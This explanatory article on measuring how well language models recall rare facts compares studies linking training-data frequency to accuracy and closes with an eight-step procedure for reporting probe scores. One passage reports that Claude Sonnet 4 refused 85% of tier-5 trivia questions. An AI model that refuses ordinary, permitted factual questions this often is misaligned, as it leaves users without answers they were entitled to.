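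Even a good count of how often a fact appears in training data leaves many errors unexplained. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted the training documents that contain both parts of a fact, for each of 1,197 facts, and asked OLMo 7B about these facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of the count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. In English, a rule predicting that the model will answer correctly if at least 108 documents contain the fact was right for 82% of the facts.

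The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would do nearly as well as the rule. The rule's errors are more informative. Only 7 were correct answers about rarer facts. The other 210 or so were wrong answers about facts whose two names appear together in at least 108 documents. Exposure alone can't explain these wrong answers, so they are a good place to look for masking.

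The rule also failed in the opposite direction in other languages. In Catalan, the model correctly answered 384 questions about facts below the Catalan cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to the model having read the same facts in English. A count in one language can therefore understate how much the model has read about a fact.

### One question about two subjects

Questions about obscure subjects may also be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by asking the same question about a common and a rare entity of the same kind, such as two universities. They automatically generated 283,455 such pairs, each with four answer options. They measured an entity's frequency by its number of relationships in the database DBpedia, which is only a proxy for how often the training text mentions it.

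All 16 models did worse on the rare entities. Zong and colleagues then added a stricter second round for correct answers where the model had seemed unsure of the fact and wrong answers where it had seemed sure. In this round, the model had to judge four statements as true or false and get all four right.

| Model | Common entity | Rare entity | Common, after second round | Rare, after second round |
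|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 79.7% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 55.0% |

After the second round, GPT-4o's lead over the much smaller Llama model on rare entities shrinks from 17 points to 1. This doesn't show that the two know about equally much, because Zong and colleagues calculated Llama's uncertainty from its probabilities but had to ask GPT-4o how sure it was. Comparing common and rare entities within each model is safer. For GPT-4o, the gap between them roughly triples after the second round, from 7.4 to 23.9 points.

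Each pair asks the same question about two entities, but the correct answers differ. The common university's correct answer may also be a more familiar name, and a preference for familiar options would then widen the gap. Because the options include both correct answers, one could check how often a model picks the common entity's answer when asked about the rare one. If it does so in clearly more than a third of its errors, the answer's familiarity is probably the reason.

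### How do newer models score?

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. It uses four-option questions about frequent entities and about entities whose names appear exactly once in that text. It also includes questions about events that took place after the models' release.

| OLMo 2 | Frequent entities | Seen once | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
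| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 33–34% |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 36–38% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 44% |

The models seem to recognise many facts about entities they have seen once, but the last column suggests that the 25% expected from random guessing is too low a baseline for estimating how many. Ye and colleagues had removed every question about later events that any of the three models could answer without options, and the largest model still chose correctly 44% of the time, so it must have been ruling out implausible options. Its score of 68.2% on entities seen once means that it recognises about 58% of those facts if the baseline is 25%, but about 43% if the baseline is 44%. The lower estimate is also approximate, because news questions may be easier or harder to guess than the others.

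Part of the gap between frequent and rare entities also depends on the prompt. Adding five example questions to the prompt raised the smallest model's score on entities seen once from 53.6% to 63.3%, but raised its score on frequent entities by only two points. The examples did not improve the largest model's scores.

Ye and colleagues argue that the models encode rare facts better than they express them, because a classifier reading the smallest model's hidden states scored 84%, while the model itself scored 54%. They acknowledge elsewhere that the two scores aren't directly comparable. The classifier judges whether an answer is correct, while the model chooses among four options.

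The strongest models' training text isn't public, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity according to which models can answer them. Six reference models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the boundaries between tiers. For example, a question belongs to tier 6 if Gemini 3.1 Pro answers it correctly but the next weaker reference model, Kimi K2.5, doesn't. The questions cover facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of computer scientists. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its seven tier scores.

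Li tested 201 models, some released as late as June 2026. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5 by 6.8 points overall (82.6% against 75.8%) but by 23.5 points in tier 6 (67.4% against 43.9%). An overall score can therefore hide most of the difference between two strong models, because both answer nearly all the easy questions. In tier 7, the best models reached 22–28%.

Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 7 points in tier 1, 30 points in tier 4 and 2 points in tier 7. This supports the idea that size helps most in the middle tiers. But the tiers can't show that obscurity causes errors, because questions were put in high tiers when weaker models missed them.

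Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, but most of this drop could reflect greater caution rather than lost knowledge. Refusals count as wrong answers, and in tier 5 the older model refused to answer 15% of the questions while the newer one refused 85%.

### When the training text is secret

Averaging by answer works with any model, because it needs only the model's answers and the correct ones. Probability ratios also need the probability of each candidate, which many closed models don't provide. Grouping by fact frequency needs the training text, which the developers of closed models keep private.

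Li's results show how well some substitutes predict which facts models can recall. For questions about institutions and places, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions that had an article on the subject. The correlation with English page views was higher, at 0.77, but Li had page views for only 78 questions. For computer scientists, the correlation with citations was about 0.58. Squaring these correlations shows that language editions account for about a quarter of the variation, page views for about 60%, and citations for about a third.

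All three measure how popular the subject is, but a popular subject can have obscure facts. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, often repeat its name but seldom mention the year it opened. When an institution or place had articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For those with articles in one to five languages, the figures were 30% and 26%.

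Counting how often the subject and the answer appear together in a public text avoids this problem. Gottesman and colleagues found that their Wikipedia counts predicted models' answers better than page views did, even for models trained on much broader text. They tested only small open models, so the result is less certain for the largest closed ones. The counts are still the best available substitute because they are specific to each fact.

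### How to report a probe score

The following procedure combines these methods. The first four steps work for any model.

1. Describe the test. Give the exact model version, the prompts, the list of competing answers and any example questions. Say whether the model could reason before answering. Report correct, wrong and refused answers as separate percentages.

2. Report P@1 for each relation next to the majority baseline. Take the most common answer from separate facts if possible, so that the baseline doesn't benefit from seeing the test.

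3. Report the average by answer next to 1/K, where K is the number of distinct correct answers. State how many facts each answer has. To estimate the margin of error, resample the facts of each answer at random, with repetition, and recalculate the score a thousand times.

4. Ask every question again without its subject, using at least three placeholders. Report the favourite answer for each and how often it is correct. If the placeholders produce different favourites, say so.

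5. If the model provides probabilities, divide each candidate's probability by its average over other subjects, choosing those subjects so that every answer is correct equally often among them. Report how many wrong answers become correct and how many correct answers become wrong. The first number suggests how much masking there is, and the second shows what the correction costs.

6. Count how often each fact's subject and object appear together in the training text. If the text is private, use Wikipedia and label the count as a substitute. Check a hundred matches by hand and report how many really refer to the right subject and object.

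7. Sort the facts into groups such as 0, 1–9, 10–99, 100–999 and 1,000 or more. For each group, give the number of facts, P@1 and the average by answer. If a group has too few facts for a reliable average, merge it with its neighbour.

8. Compare models group by group, on the same facts. If one model leads on frequent facts and another on rare ones, report both results instead of a single ranking. Publish the answers and counts for each fact, so that others can apply different weights.
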